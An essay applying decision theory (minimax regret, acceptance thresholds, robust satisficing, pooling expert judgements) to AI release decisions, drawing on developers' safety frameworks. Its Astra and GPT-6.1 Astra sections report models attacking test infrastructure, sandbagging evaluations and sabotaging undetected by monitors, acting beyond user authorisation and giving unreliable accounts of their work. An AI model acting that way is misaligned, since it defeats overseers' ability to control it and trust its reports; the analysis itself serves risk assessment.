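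Dividing also makes the decision less sensitive to small changes in the estimates. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), a planner who cannot divide should choose whichever treatment would have gone to more than half the population. If experts revise the low end of full release from −80 to −101, the ideal share of people given the model falls from 56% to just under 50%. A committee that can divide reduces the share by about six percentage points, but one that can't must switch from releasing the model to everyone to releasing it to no one.

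Other rules don't recommend this kind of division. A maximin committee would release the model to nobody. A Bayesian committee that compares average outcomes would release it to everyone if the probability of the bad state were below 5/9 and to nobody if it were above. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) notes that even minimax regret may not favour dividing people if doing so has large fixed costs or raises moral objections. In the example, a fixed cost of more than about 36 would make full release better than the 5/9 split.

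The usual moral objection to partial release is that equals deserve equal treatment. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of being selected beforehand, as with jury service, random tax audits and draft lotteries. This answer is adequate for access to a tutoring program, but it doesn't justify harm to people who never use the model and suffer from what others do with it.

Partial release can also help a group that disagrees. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, observes that institutions often favour existing policy and so may never learn whether the alternative is better. He extends the argument for dividing to voting and to negotiation between two parties. Suppose two members must both consent to any release. Both value full release at 100 at best, but one values it at −50 at worst and the other at −150. If the choice is all or nothing, minimax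 regret leads the first to favour full release and the second to favour withholding, so the model stays withheld. If they can choose a share, their ideal shares are about 67% and 40%. Both prefer 40% to nothing because it reduces each member's largest regret from 100 to 60. The agreement depends on both members using minimax regret. A member who goes by averages and expects release to do more harm than good would oppose any share.

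### When harm does not follow the number of users

The calculation assumes that releasing a model to half as many people does half as much harm. Manski's argument likewise assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anybody else. He gives climate policy as a case where this assumption fails, because governments can regulate some emitters and not others, but all emissions affect the same planet.

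Many of the worst risks from AI resemble emissions in this respect. Suppose that in the bad state ten people among all users would use the model's hidden ability to cause a catastrophe, that any one of them is enough, and that the catastrophe accounts for the entire −80. A random 5% of users has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, so releasing to that group brings 40% of the expected harm for 5% of the benefit. At a share of 5/9, the chance is over 99.9%. Releasing to a random share of users therefore helps little when a few of them can cause all the harm. The minimax regret choice is now to release to about a quarter of users, and its largest regret is about 75, only slightly below the 80 from full release.

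Choosing users carefully can reduce harm much more than choosing them at random. In the running example, staged release has 40% of full release's benefit in the good state and an eighth of its harm in the bad state, where it is worth −10. Releasing to a random 40% of users would be worth −32 in the bad state, assuming harm is proportional to the number of users. Manski distinguishes dividing similar people at random from profiling, which means treating people differently because of something known about them. Vetted access is a form of profiling, and its value depends on whether the vetting keeps out people who would misuse the model.

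Some harms grow faster than the number of users. One bank that relies on a flawed model may lose money, but if every bank relies on it, they could all make the same mistake on the same day. If harm grows with the square of the share of users who receive the system, the minimax-regret choice is to release it to about two-thirds of them. This caps regret at about 34, so partial release limits regret better than it does when harm is proportional to the share. But a small release then gives little warning of the harm a large one would cause. Manski notes that social interactions can make a full-scale programme turn out differently from a small experiment.

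Partial release doesn't work for a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Anyone who has the file can copy it, so giving it to 5/9 of users in effect gives it to everyone, and the developer can't take it back. The committee can offer the model through an online service first, but that won't show what people will do with it once they remove its safeguards.

The argument for a random division is strongest when harm falls mainly on the model's users, grows roughly in proportion to their number, appears quickly and stops when the developer withdraws access. An online tutor or a health-advice assistant comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a model that might help someone make a pathogen does not, even if the developer keeps the weights secret.

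### What a gradual rollout teaches

The calculations so far treat the committee's choice as final. In a gradual rollout, the committee can change the share as it learns. Under Manski's *adaptive minimax regret*, it repeats the calculation in each period and chooses the share that minimises the largest regret given what it knows at the time. It therefore doesn't treat the first users worse for the sake of later ones.

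His example is a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Without it, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so the rule assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils to the programme. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first grade, so their final average must be between 0.9 and 3.9. The share assigned to the programme rises to 40%, then to 50%, 70% and finally 100% as more results arrive. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, Manski (2007) proposes a similar system for medicines, with limited sales during long-term trials and wider sales as the evidence improves.

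In the choice between withholding and full release, early results that raised the low end of full release from −80 to −40 would increase the share of people given access from 56% to 71%. Results that instead lowered the high end from 100 to 60 would reduce the share from 56% to 43%. The developer can make this reduction only if it can remove people's access.

Learning during a staged release can greatly reduce regret. Suppose the committee begins with staged release, finds out which state it is in a quarter of the way through the period that the values cover, and then moves to full release or withdraws the model. If value accumulates evenly, its regret is 15 in the good state and 2.5 in the bad state, compared with a largest regret of 60 if it keeps to staged release throughout. But suppose the first quarter would pass without incident in either state, and the committee takes the lack of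 incidents as proof of safety and moves to full release. In the bad state its regret is then 62.5, compared with 10 if it had kept to staged release.

A quiet period should reassure a committee more if a dangerous model would probably have caused trouble by then. Halpern and Leung suggest giving each hypothesis a weight, lowering that weight when the hypothesis predicts the evidence less well than its rivals do, and multiplying regrets by the weights. Without weights, a committee that still considers both a safe and a dangerous model possible learns nothing from a quiet month, because either could produce one.

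Suppose both states start with a weight of 1, the good state never produces an incident, and the bad state has a 10% chance of producing a visible one each month. After three quiet months, the weight of the bad state is about 0.73. The weighted regret of full release is then about 58, just below the 60 for staged release, so the committee expands access. If the monthly chance of an incident is only 1%, the committee has to wait 29 months.

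Halpern and Leung stress that this method is suitable only if the process producing the evidence is stable. A rollout may not be stable, because someone planning a serious attack has good reason to behave well until access is wider, and the developer may update the model in the meantime.

The choice of early users also affects what a pilot can show. Manski criticises conventional trials for relying on volunteers and for being so short that researchers measure substitutes, such as cholesterol, instead of heart attacks. A pilot with vetted users can have the same faults. Its participants are unusually careful, it may last only a few weeks, and the developer may count refused requests because it can't yet observe harm. Adding a random sample of ordinary users would tell the committee more about typical use, and the extra risk may be acceptable for a tutor or a health-advice assistant. For a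 model that could help a few people cause a catastrophe, random sampling would bring back much of the danger that vetting was meant to prevent, so the committee has to rely more on tests before release.

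## Acceptance thresholds and what AI developers do

A committee using an acceptance threshold fixes a level of risk in advance, rejects any option above it, and may adopt any option below it. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret instead rank options against one another. AI developers' published safety policies mostly use acceptance thresholds, though they rarely state the level of risk as a number.

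### What has to pass

Suppose the committee sets the limit at a loss of 20. If it tests the low end of each range, withholding (0) and staged release (−10) pass and full release (−80) fails. If it tests the midpoint, full release also passes, at 10. Requiring the whole range to pass is the same as testing the low end, which is the worst value. A limit of 20 therefore doesn't settle whether full release is acceptable until the committee specifies what it will compare with that limit.

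Many risk limits are set as probabilities, and even the middle of a range of probabilities is ambiguous. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe. The experts' best guess is 0.5%, but they consider anything from 0.01% to 5% plausible. The best guess passes, but the highest plausible probability fails. The average of the lowest and highest figures, about 2.5%, also fails. Their geometric mean, 0.22% (about 22 times the lowest figure and a 22nd of the highest), passes.

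More than one option can pass a limit, so the committee may need a second rule to choose between them. When it tests the low end of each range, withholding and staged release both pass. The midpoint rule would then select staged release, and maximin would select withholding. A threshold still has some advantages over the earlier rules. It lets the committee accept a possible loss of 10 for a possible gain of 40, which maximin forbids. Adding a reckless proposal to the list can't change whether staged release passes, although it can change which option has the smallest maximum regret. A disadvantage is that the committee considers benefits only for options that pass. If the limit is a loss of 20, an option worth −19 to 1 passes, but one worth −21 to 4,000 fails.

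Whether an option passes can also depend on things unrelated to the model. If the limit is 60, full release fails because its low end is −80. The government payment from the earlier example, worth 20 in the bad state, raises that low end to −60, so full release passes. The committee can prevent this by comparing each option with withholding in the same state. In the bad state, full release is 80 worse than withholding with or without the payment.

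That comparison creates another problem when several developers use it. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model protects people less if criminals can use another one. But small increases in risk add up across an industry. If five developers may each add just under one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they can add nearly five points.

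In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt shared standards and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, one aim was to keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. The standards would reduce the pressure to match a rival's weaker safeguards, but someone would still have to set a limit for the industry's combined risk.

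### Robust satisficing

A threshold can also require an option to do acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Choosing an option this way is called *robust satisficing*; to *satisfice* is to settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. Robust satisficing is central to robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for long-term policy problems. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model many times under different assumptions. They look for conditions in which the policy fails, revise it to cope with them, and run it again. The decision makers then see where each policy is vulnerable and weigh the remaining trade-offs themselves.

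Suppose the committee accepts any outcome whose regret is at most 60. In the linked example, staged release is acceptable in both states, withholding only in the bad state, and full release only in the good one, so staged release is the robust choice. If the committee instead accepts any outcome that loses no more than 20, withholding is also acceptable in both states, because missed benefits no longer count as failures.

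The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad, in *Tough enough?* (2022), look for a justification of robust satisficing in decision theory and in the theory of voting. Robust satisficing appeals to decision theorists because experts who cannot defend a probability can often still say whether an outcome would be tolerable. In the comparison with voting, each plausible future can be treated as a voter who approves every option that would turn out acceptably in it, and the option with the most approvals wins. Nobody has to compare a large gain in one future with a small loss in another.

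Mogensen and Thorstad also raise two challenges. One is that robust satisficing may rely on probabilities after all. An option that is acceptable in 90% of futures seems safer than one that is acceptable in 50%, but this is a good reason to prefer it only if the futures are about equally likely. Splitting the good state in two changes full release from acceptable in one state out of two to acceptable in two out of three, although the committee has learned nothing. The committee could require an acceptable result in every future, but then a single far-fetched future can rule an option out.

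The other challenge is to justify stopping at "good enough". A version of staged release worth −9 in the bad state and 45 in the good one is better than the original in both states. But both versions are acceptable in both states, so a pure satisficer may pick either. Minimax regret, which also favours robust options, would select the better version. Satisficers can reply that searching for the best option takes time and that the numbers are too rough for fine distinctions. That is a fair reason to ignore a difference of a point or two between options that are hard to compare, but not to adopt an option that everyone agrees is worse.

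Lempert's method would be hard to apply in full to a deployment decision. A water agency can simulate a river under thousands of rainfall patterns, but nobody has a comparable model of what millions of people will do with an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues report in their survey of open problems that decision methods from other fields remain untested for frontier AI (the most capable models). A committee can still copy the method's search for failures. For example, if it favours staged release, it can ask what would make that go badly. If it realises that a hacking tool might leak from the vetted group, it can tighten the access terms before it votes.

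### How OpenAI organises the decision

At OpenAI, an internal group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. It reviews a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a report on those too. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or different conditions of release. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice.

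The advisory group judges whether one proposed deployment is safe enough. OpenAI publishes no formula for choosing among several options in either the *Preparedness Framework* or its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets new legal requirements. The group is also supposed to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. Such a process starts with the release the company wants and scales it back only as much as necessary.

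In the running example, such a process would consider full release first. If the limit on losses is 100, full release passes, and the group need not consider whether staged release would be better. If the limit is 20, full release fails and the group considers staged release next. The group therefore chooses the first acceptable option on the developer's list, which may not be the one the midpoint rule or minimax regret would select. Requiring every proposal to include a more cautious alternative, valued in the same scenarios, would at least show the group how the two compare.

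None of the numbers in the two documents is an acceptance threshold. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These figures determine which harms OpenAI has to consider, but not how probable such a harm must be for OpenAI to refuse to release the model.

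That second question concerns *residual risk*, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It considers the scale and probability of the harm and allows for "appropriate safety margins". It also records why it found the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning.

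A safety margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit. With a limit of 20 and a margin of 5, the committee's estimated loss must be no more than 15. A margin protects against a mistaken best guess only if it is about as large as the mistake could be. For full release in the running example, the low end is 90 points below the midpoint, so a margin of 5 on the midpoint would give almost no protection. A committee could make the margin a fraction of the distance from its central estimate to the low end, which would be close to using the Hurwicz rule with a fixed weight.

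### Worst-case about ability, but not about safeguards

One practice in the *Frontier Governance Framework* does resemble a formal rule. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This is worst-case reasoning about what a model can do, and it fits the company's view that a test result is only a lower bound on ability. The *Preparedness Framework* similarly suggests using a conservative upper bound on the real performance of models that may deliberately underperform on tests.

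OpenAI also says that certain tests can help rule out a capability. This is in some tension with the idea that every test gives only a lower bound, because a lower bound cannot strictly show that a capability is absent. In practice, "ruled out" has to mean that the remaining possibility is small enough to ignore, so even this cautious step depends on an unstated threshold.

OpenAI used the practice for a model called Astra in August 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that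 did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

By 1 September the evidence was much stronger, because Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, so the early precaution was justified. The company also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It planned to release Astra broadly but give its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, so some abilities would get a full release and others a staged one.

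OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards differently from its capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, it could underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the internal monitors. OpenAI released the model, noting that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring.

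A worst-case reasoner would have treated these results differently. An 8.5% failure rate on single requests gives a persistent attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. That figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has other defences, including automated classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts. But a worst-case reasoner would also consider what happens if those defences fail together. Astra let through about a fifth as many forbidden requests as Sol, but that doesn't guarantee less harm. If each success did five times as much damage, the expected harm from the same number of requests would be slightly higher than with Sol.

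OpenAI could hardly have applied worst-case reasoning at both steps. All safeguards could always conceivably fail, so a company that assumed both that its model had the dangerous ability and that its safeguards were useless would never release a capable model. Using judgement at the second step is reasonable, but it limits the effect of the caution at the first. Assuming the worst about capability determines which safeguards the company must build, but not how sure it must be that they work.

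In the running example, suppose the committee assumes that the model has the dangerous ability, so full release would be worth −80 without safeguards. Experts believe the safeguards would prevent between 60% and 95% of that harm, which leaves a loss of between 32 and 4. If the limit is 20, full release fails when the committee uses the lower estimate of the safeguards' effectiveness. It passes when the committee uses the midpoint, because the loss is then 18, but fails again if the committee adds a safety margin of 5. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is compatible with all three procedures. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, similarly argues that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so don't amount to much of a commitment.

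OpenAI has said that it will revise the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described another version as in preparation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added the aim of requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Such a safety case will help with the problem described here only if it states the required level of assurance.

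### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers' policies have much in common with OpenAI's. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, lists shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These include conditions for halting development, tests designed not to underestimate what a model can do, and arrangements for oversight and revision.

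Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also chose the more cautious option in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety case before the external release of a model that reaches one. A governance body within the company decides whether the case is adequate. Like OpenAI's "sufficiently", "adequate" does not specify whether the low end of the range or the best guess has to pass.

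Anthropic has also begun to publish periodic reports on the risk from its models as a group, including some that it uses only internally. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the format, covering the models deployed that summer. It rated the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A periodic report can detect risk that builds up over several releases, each of which passed its own test, but it is less useful for choosing how to release the next model. The August 2026 report, according to the list of contents in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, but a committee comparing staged with full release would need the benefits of each option.

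### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first Astra model, on 3 September 2026 and planned to launch its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the new model, which acted beyond what users had authorised and gave unreliable accounts of its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

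Saachi Jain of OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", wording that suggests a threshold. The problem was the model's behaviour, not a newly discovered ability to build weapons or attack computers. Such behaviour still matters under the *Preparedness Framework*, because OpenAI can argue that a highly capable model is safe by showing that it reliably follows instructions. The company gives lying to users as an example of evidence against that claim.

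Almost any rule could have produced this decision, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI gives great weight to the worst case. Users already had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement when OpenAI shelved its successor. Suppose releasing the new model would be worth between −30 and 15 compared with keeping the existing one. Maximin rejects the release, and so does the midpoint rule, which scores it at −7.5. Minimax regret also rejects it, because releasing could cause a regret of 30 and shelving at most 15. So does a rule that limits the worst-case loss to 20. Under the Hurwicz rule, a committee would release the model only if it gave the worst case a weight below one-third.

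The rules would disagree if the new model offered a much larger improvement. With a high end of 50, the midpoint rule gives a score of 10 and favours release. So does minimax regret, since shelving the model could now cause a regret of 50. Maximin and the limit of 20 would still reject it. A developer reveals more about its rule when it withholds a model that would have been extremely useful, or releases one despite a serious possible loss. The release of GPT-6 Astra is more informative because OpenAI accepted a known weakness in monitoring to get a large gain in capability, so it cannot have been applying maximin to every conceivable failure.

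### When the best guess is low and the range is wide

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. METR had reviewed Anthropic's previous report, focusing on the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes anticipated in the update.

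In October 2026 METR published its review of the new report's section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These conclusions are consistent because METR could think a low risk most likely while the evidence could not exclude a much higher one.

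Neither organisation's words translate directly into numbers, so the following figures are invented. The earlier experts' best guess for the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, and they consider anything from 0.01% to 5% plausible. Suppose keeping a model in use is worth 10 if nothing goes wrong and −1,000 if there is a catastrophe, while withdrawing it is worth 0. If *q* is the probability of a catastrophe, keeping the model is worth 10 − 1,010*q* on average, which is positive when *q* is below about 0.99%.

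| Rule | Keep in use | Withdraw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at the best guess | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| Midpoint of the plausible averages | −15 | 0 | Withdraw |
| Worst plausible average | −40.5 | 0 | Withdraw |
| Largest probability-weighted regret (lower is better) | 50 | 10 | Withdraw |

A committee keeps the model if it goes by its best guess and withdraws it if it uses any of the other three rules. An acceptance threshold of 1% gives either answer, depending on whether the committee applies it to the best guess or to the highest plausible probability. Robust satisficing could also give either answer, depending on how the committee spaces the probabilities it tests. Suppose it counts keeping the model as acceptable whenever the average result is above zero. If it tests evenly spaced probabilities between 0.01% and 5%, keeping the model is acceptable at about a fifth of them. If each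 probability is instead the same multiple of the one before, the share rises to about three-quarters. This is the problem of hidden probabilities that Mogensen and Thorstad describe.

Better evidence can therefore change the choice without changing the best guess. If new tests reduced the highest plausible probability from 5% to below about 2%, the midpoint rule would switch to keeping the model. The rules based on the worst average and the largest regret would switch once it fell to about 1%. Committees using any of these three rules have good reason to want such tests, but a committee that looks only at the best guess has no reason to pay for them unless they might change that guess.

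A rating of "low" also means little unless we know how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe were worth −100,000 instead of −1,000, the average would be positive only when its probability was below 0.01%, and even the committee that goes by its best guess would withdraw the model. Anthropic and METR could therefore both rate the risk as "low" and still disagree about whether to continue.

METR based its best guess mainly on the limits of what Anthropic's models could do, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reasoning supports a decision about the models METR considered, but gives little support to one about more capable successors. A committee that accepts the argument should record which abilities would undermine it and decide again when a model has them.

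## Combining members who disagree about facts and values

The choice rules need a single range for each option, or a single set of probabilities. Committee members rarely agree on either, so the committee has to pool their reports. We assume for now that every member reports honestly.

### Four ways to pool three ranges

Suppose members A, B and C all accept the earlier range for staged release, −10 to 40, but disagree about full release. A puts it between −40 and 120, B between −60 and 100, and C between −140 and 80. Staged release scores 15 under the midpoint rule, and the choice depends on how the committee pools the three ranges for full release.

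| Pooling rule | Pooled range | Midpoint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest span | −140 to 120 | −10 | Staged release |
| Overlap | −40 to 80 | 20 | Full release |
| Average of the ends | −80 to 100 | 10 | Staged release |
| Medians of the ends | −60 to 100 | 20 | Full release |

Which rule makes sense depends on why the members disagree. Taking the widest span is reasonable if any of them might be right, for example because C has thought of a way for the release to fail that A and B missed. But the span never narrows as members join, so a large committee tends to look more uncertain than a small one with the same evidence. One member could also widen it a lot by exaggerating.

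Taking the overlap of the members' ranges makes sense only if every range contains the truth, so that a value outside even one of them is impossible. Manski's three sets of patients met this condition because each set of data ruled out some values. But A's low end of −40 may mean only that A couldn't think of anything worse. In that case, taking the overlap means discarding C's warning because A failed to imagine it.

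Averaging assumes that the members are equally accurate and that their errors partly cancel. The errors won't cancel if all three relied on the same flawed test. Taking medians assumes that most members are roughly right and that an extreme figure is probably a mistake. If C, the committee's only biologist, had said −1,400, the pooled low end would still be −60. This protects against a typing error, but it also means that the committee could ignore a well-founded warning from the member who knows the most biology.

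Now suppose C's range is −140 to −50. It no longer shares any numbers with A's range, so the overlap is empty. The other rules still give an answer (the medians are still −60 and 100), which hides the conflict. If A and C are describing the same thing, at least one of them is wrong. The committee should find out why they disagree before it pools any ranges. It should first check whether one of them reported plausible averages and the other plausible outcomes.

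All four rules can fail when members hold different evidence. Suppose a model can help someone make a pathogen if and only if it has two rare skills, and each skill independently has a 10% chance of being present. Member A tests for one skill and member B for the other, and both tests find the skill. Neither member knows the other's result, so each puts the probability of danger at 10%. Every pooling rule in the table combines these two reports into 10%, although the danger is certain.

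Committee members should share their evidence before anyone pools their conclusions, because they can all agree on a conclusion that their combined evidence contradicts. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) illustrates this with an urn that contains only a few white balls. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. If both have drawn white, each assumes the other drew black and answers "odd". Anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even. The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers.

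### When agreement misleads

Members can favour the same option while disagreeing about both facts and values, and their agreement may make pooling seem unnecessary. Suppose A speaks for small firms and B for large ones. If a model helps small firms catch up, releasing it is worth 10 to A and −10 to B. If it doesn't, release is worth −10 to A and 10 to B. A thinks the model will help small firms with probability 0.9, so A expects release to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. B thinks the probability is 0.1 and also expects 8.

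Both members favour release, but they can't both be right that it benefits them. At any shared probability *p*, A expects 20*p* − 10 and B expects 10 − 20*p*. These add up to zero, so one member can expect to gain only if the other expects to lose.

Mongin uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree on an option for contradictory reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin argues that an outside body deciding whether to fund the bridge needs a reason for its decision and can draw one only from the citizens' reasons, which conflict. Their agreement therefore counts neither for nor against building the bridge. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) point out in *Robust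 Voting under Uncertainty* that voting rules can attract the same kind of support. Two opposed camps may both back a two-thirds rule because each expects to have two-thirds of the votes.

A unanimous vote may still be legitimate when the voters' reasons conflict. Mongin separates what people prefer from what they are entitled to decide, and doubts that such spurious agreement undermines democratic authority. But this argument doesn't help a deployment committee much when the people at risk have no vote.

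*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes a more radical reply, attributed to the economist Yves Sprumont. According to this reply, we can't separate people's beliefs from their values by observing their choices unless we assume that an outcome is worth the same to them in every state, which we can't test. If claims about people's beliefs therefore have no firm basis, we also have no firm basis for calling an agreement spurious. This reply is weaker in a committee, where members state their probabilities and colleagues can question them.

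Other economists respect only some agreements. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) compares several tests. An agreement passes one of them if there is a single probability at which everyone affected would expect to gain. The agreement between A and B fails this test. It would pass if the losses were 4 instead of 10, because at a probability of 0.5 both would expect to gain 3. A stricter test requires that everyone expect to gain under each member's beliefs. The agreement would fail this test even with the smaller losses, because at A's probability of 0.9, B would expect to lose 2.6.

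*Robust Social Planning* (2025) discusses a "belief-neutral" criterion, which Brunnermeier and co-authors proposed because biases may have distorted people's beliefs. The criterion ranks one option above another only if that option is better under every belief in the span of the members' beliefs. In the linked example, suppose the members' probabilities of the bad state span 0.2 to 0.6. Staged release is better than withholding throughout that span, so the criterion rules out withholding. But neither full nor staged release is better than the other throughout the span, so the criterion doesn't rank those two, and the committee still needs a rule for choosing between them.

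### Pooling facts and values separately

Manski wanted society to set the value scale and researchers to work out what might happen. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) show that, under certain assumptions, a group that separates values from beliefs must always adopt the beliefs of one particular member, a dictator. They assume that every member has a single set of values and a single probability for each state, and that the group chooses the option with the highest expected value. They also assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. Finally, they assume that the group adopts any belief all members share, and never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

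If A's probability stays at 0.9 and B's at 0.1, but each gain is 10 and each loss is 20, both members expect 7 from release. Their combined payoff is −10 whether or not the model helps small firms, so a committee that weights their values equally will reject the release whatever probability it uses, even though both members favor it. If the committee weights their values unequally, different stakes produce the same conflict. To follow unanimous preferences in every case, it must ignore one member's values and adopt the other's beliefs.

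A committee that pools facts and values separately should therefore not promise to follow every unanimous preference. It loses little by this when the unanimity is spurious. The theorem also covers every conceivable option, but a real committee has only a few and can check directly whether all its members would gain from one of them at some shared probability.

### Overlap for stakeholders, span for experts

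Danan and colleagues allow each member to have a set of probabilities. In their example, the French government puts the chance of severe warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. A member firmly prefers one option to another if its average value is higher at every probability in that member's set. They require the group to follow any firm preference that all its members share. They also assume that for each member there are two outcomes that only that member cares about.

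Under these assumptions, the group must value outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' values. It can use only probabilities that every member with a positive weight finds plausible. The two governments can therefore use only probabilities from 40% to 50%, where their ranges overlap.

To see why, suppose the group used a 55% probability of severe warming and considered an option that matters only to France. The option is worth 52 to France if severe warming does not occur and −48 if it does. If *p* is the probability of severe warming, the option's average value to France is 52 − 100*p*, which is at least 2 at every probability France finds plausible. Britain is indifferent, so the group must accept the option. But at 55% its average value is −3, so the group would reject it. A similar option exists for any probability outside either government's set.

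If the sets don't overlap, the group has to give somebody's values no weight. The theorem also implies that if a member with a single exact probability has any weight, the whole group must use that probability, even if the evidence doesn't justify such precision, an error Manski calls "incredible certitude."

Danan and colleagues therefore study a weaker requirement, which applies only to options whose possible outcomes all members value alike. They need to assume only that everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way. The group may then use any weighted average of its members' probabilities, so the two governments can use anything from 10% to 60%. This holds even if France's range shrinks to 10% to 30% and no longer overlaps with Britain's. The group still can't use 70%, because an option worth 65 without severe warming and −35 with it would then look good to both governments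 but bad to the group.

In the linked example, using the overlap of the members' ranges leads to a different choice than using their span. Suppose A puts the probability of the bad state between 0.2 and 0.4, and B puts it between 0.3 and 0.6. Full release has a higher average than staged release at every probability in the overlap, 0.3 to 0.4. On the span, 0.2 to 0.6, neither option is always better, and maximin on the averages selects staged release, as before.

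Which result applies depends on who the members are. A board whose members speak for different groups comes close to meeting the first theorem's assumption that each member cares about something the others don't. If it wants to respect every firm shared preference, it should use the overlap. A panel of technical experts who share one value scale doesn't meet that assumption, so it can use the span. Neither theorem shows that the truth is likely to lie in the overlap, because both are about respecting preferences, not accuracy. Because the theorems apply to probabilities, a committee that has only ranges of consequences can't use them directly.

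### Degrees of plausibility and reserved judgement

A set of probabilities has the sharp boundary that Halpern and Leung objected to. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows for degrees of plausibility instead. In his model, a member can prefer an option that does slightly worse at some probability if they don't find that probability very plausible. He keeps the assumption that each member cares about something the others don't, and puts no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be.

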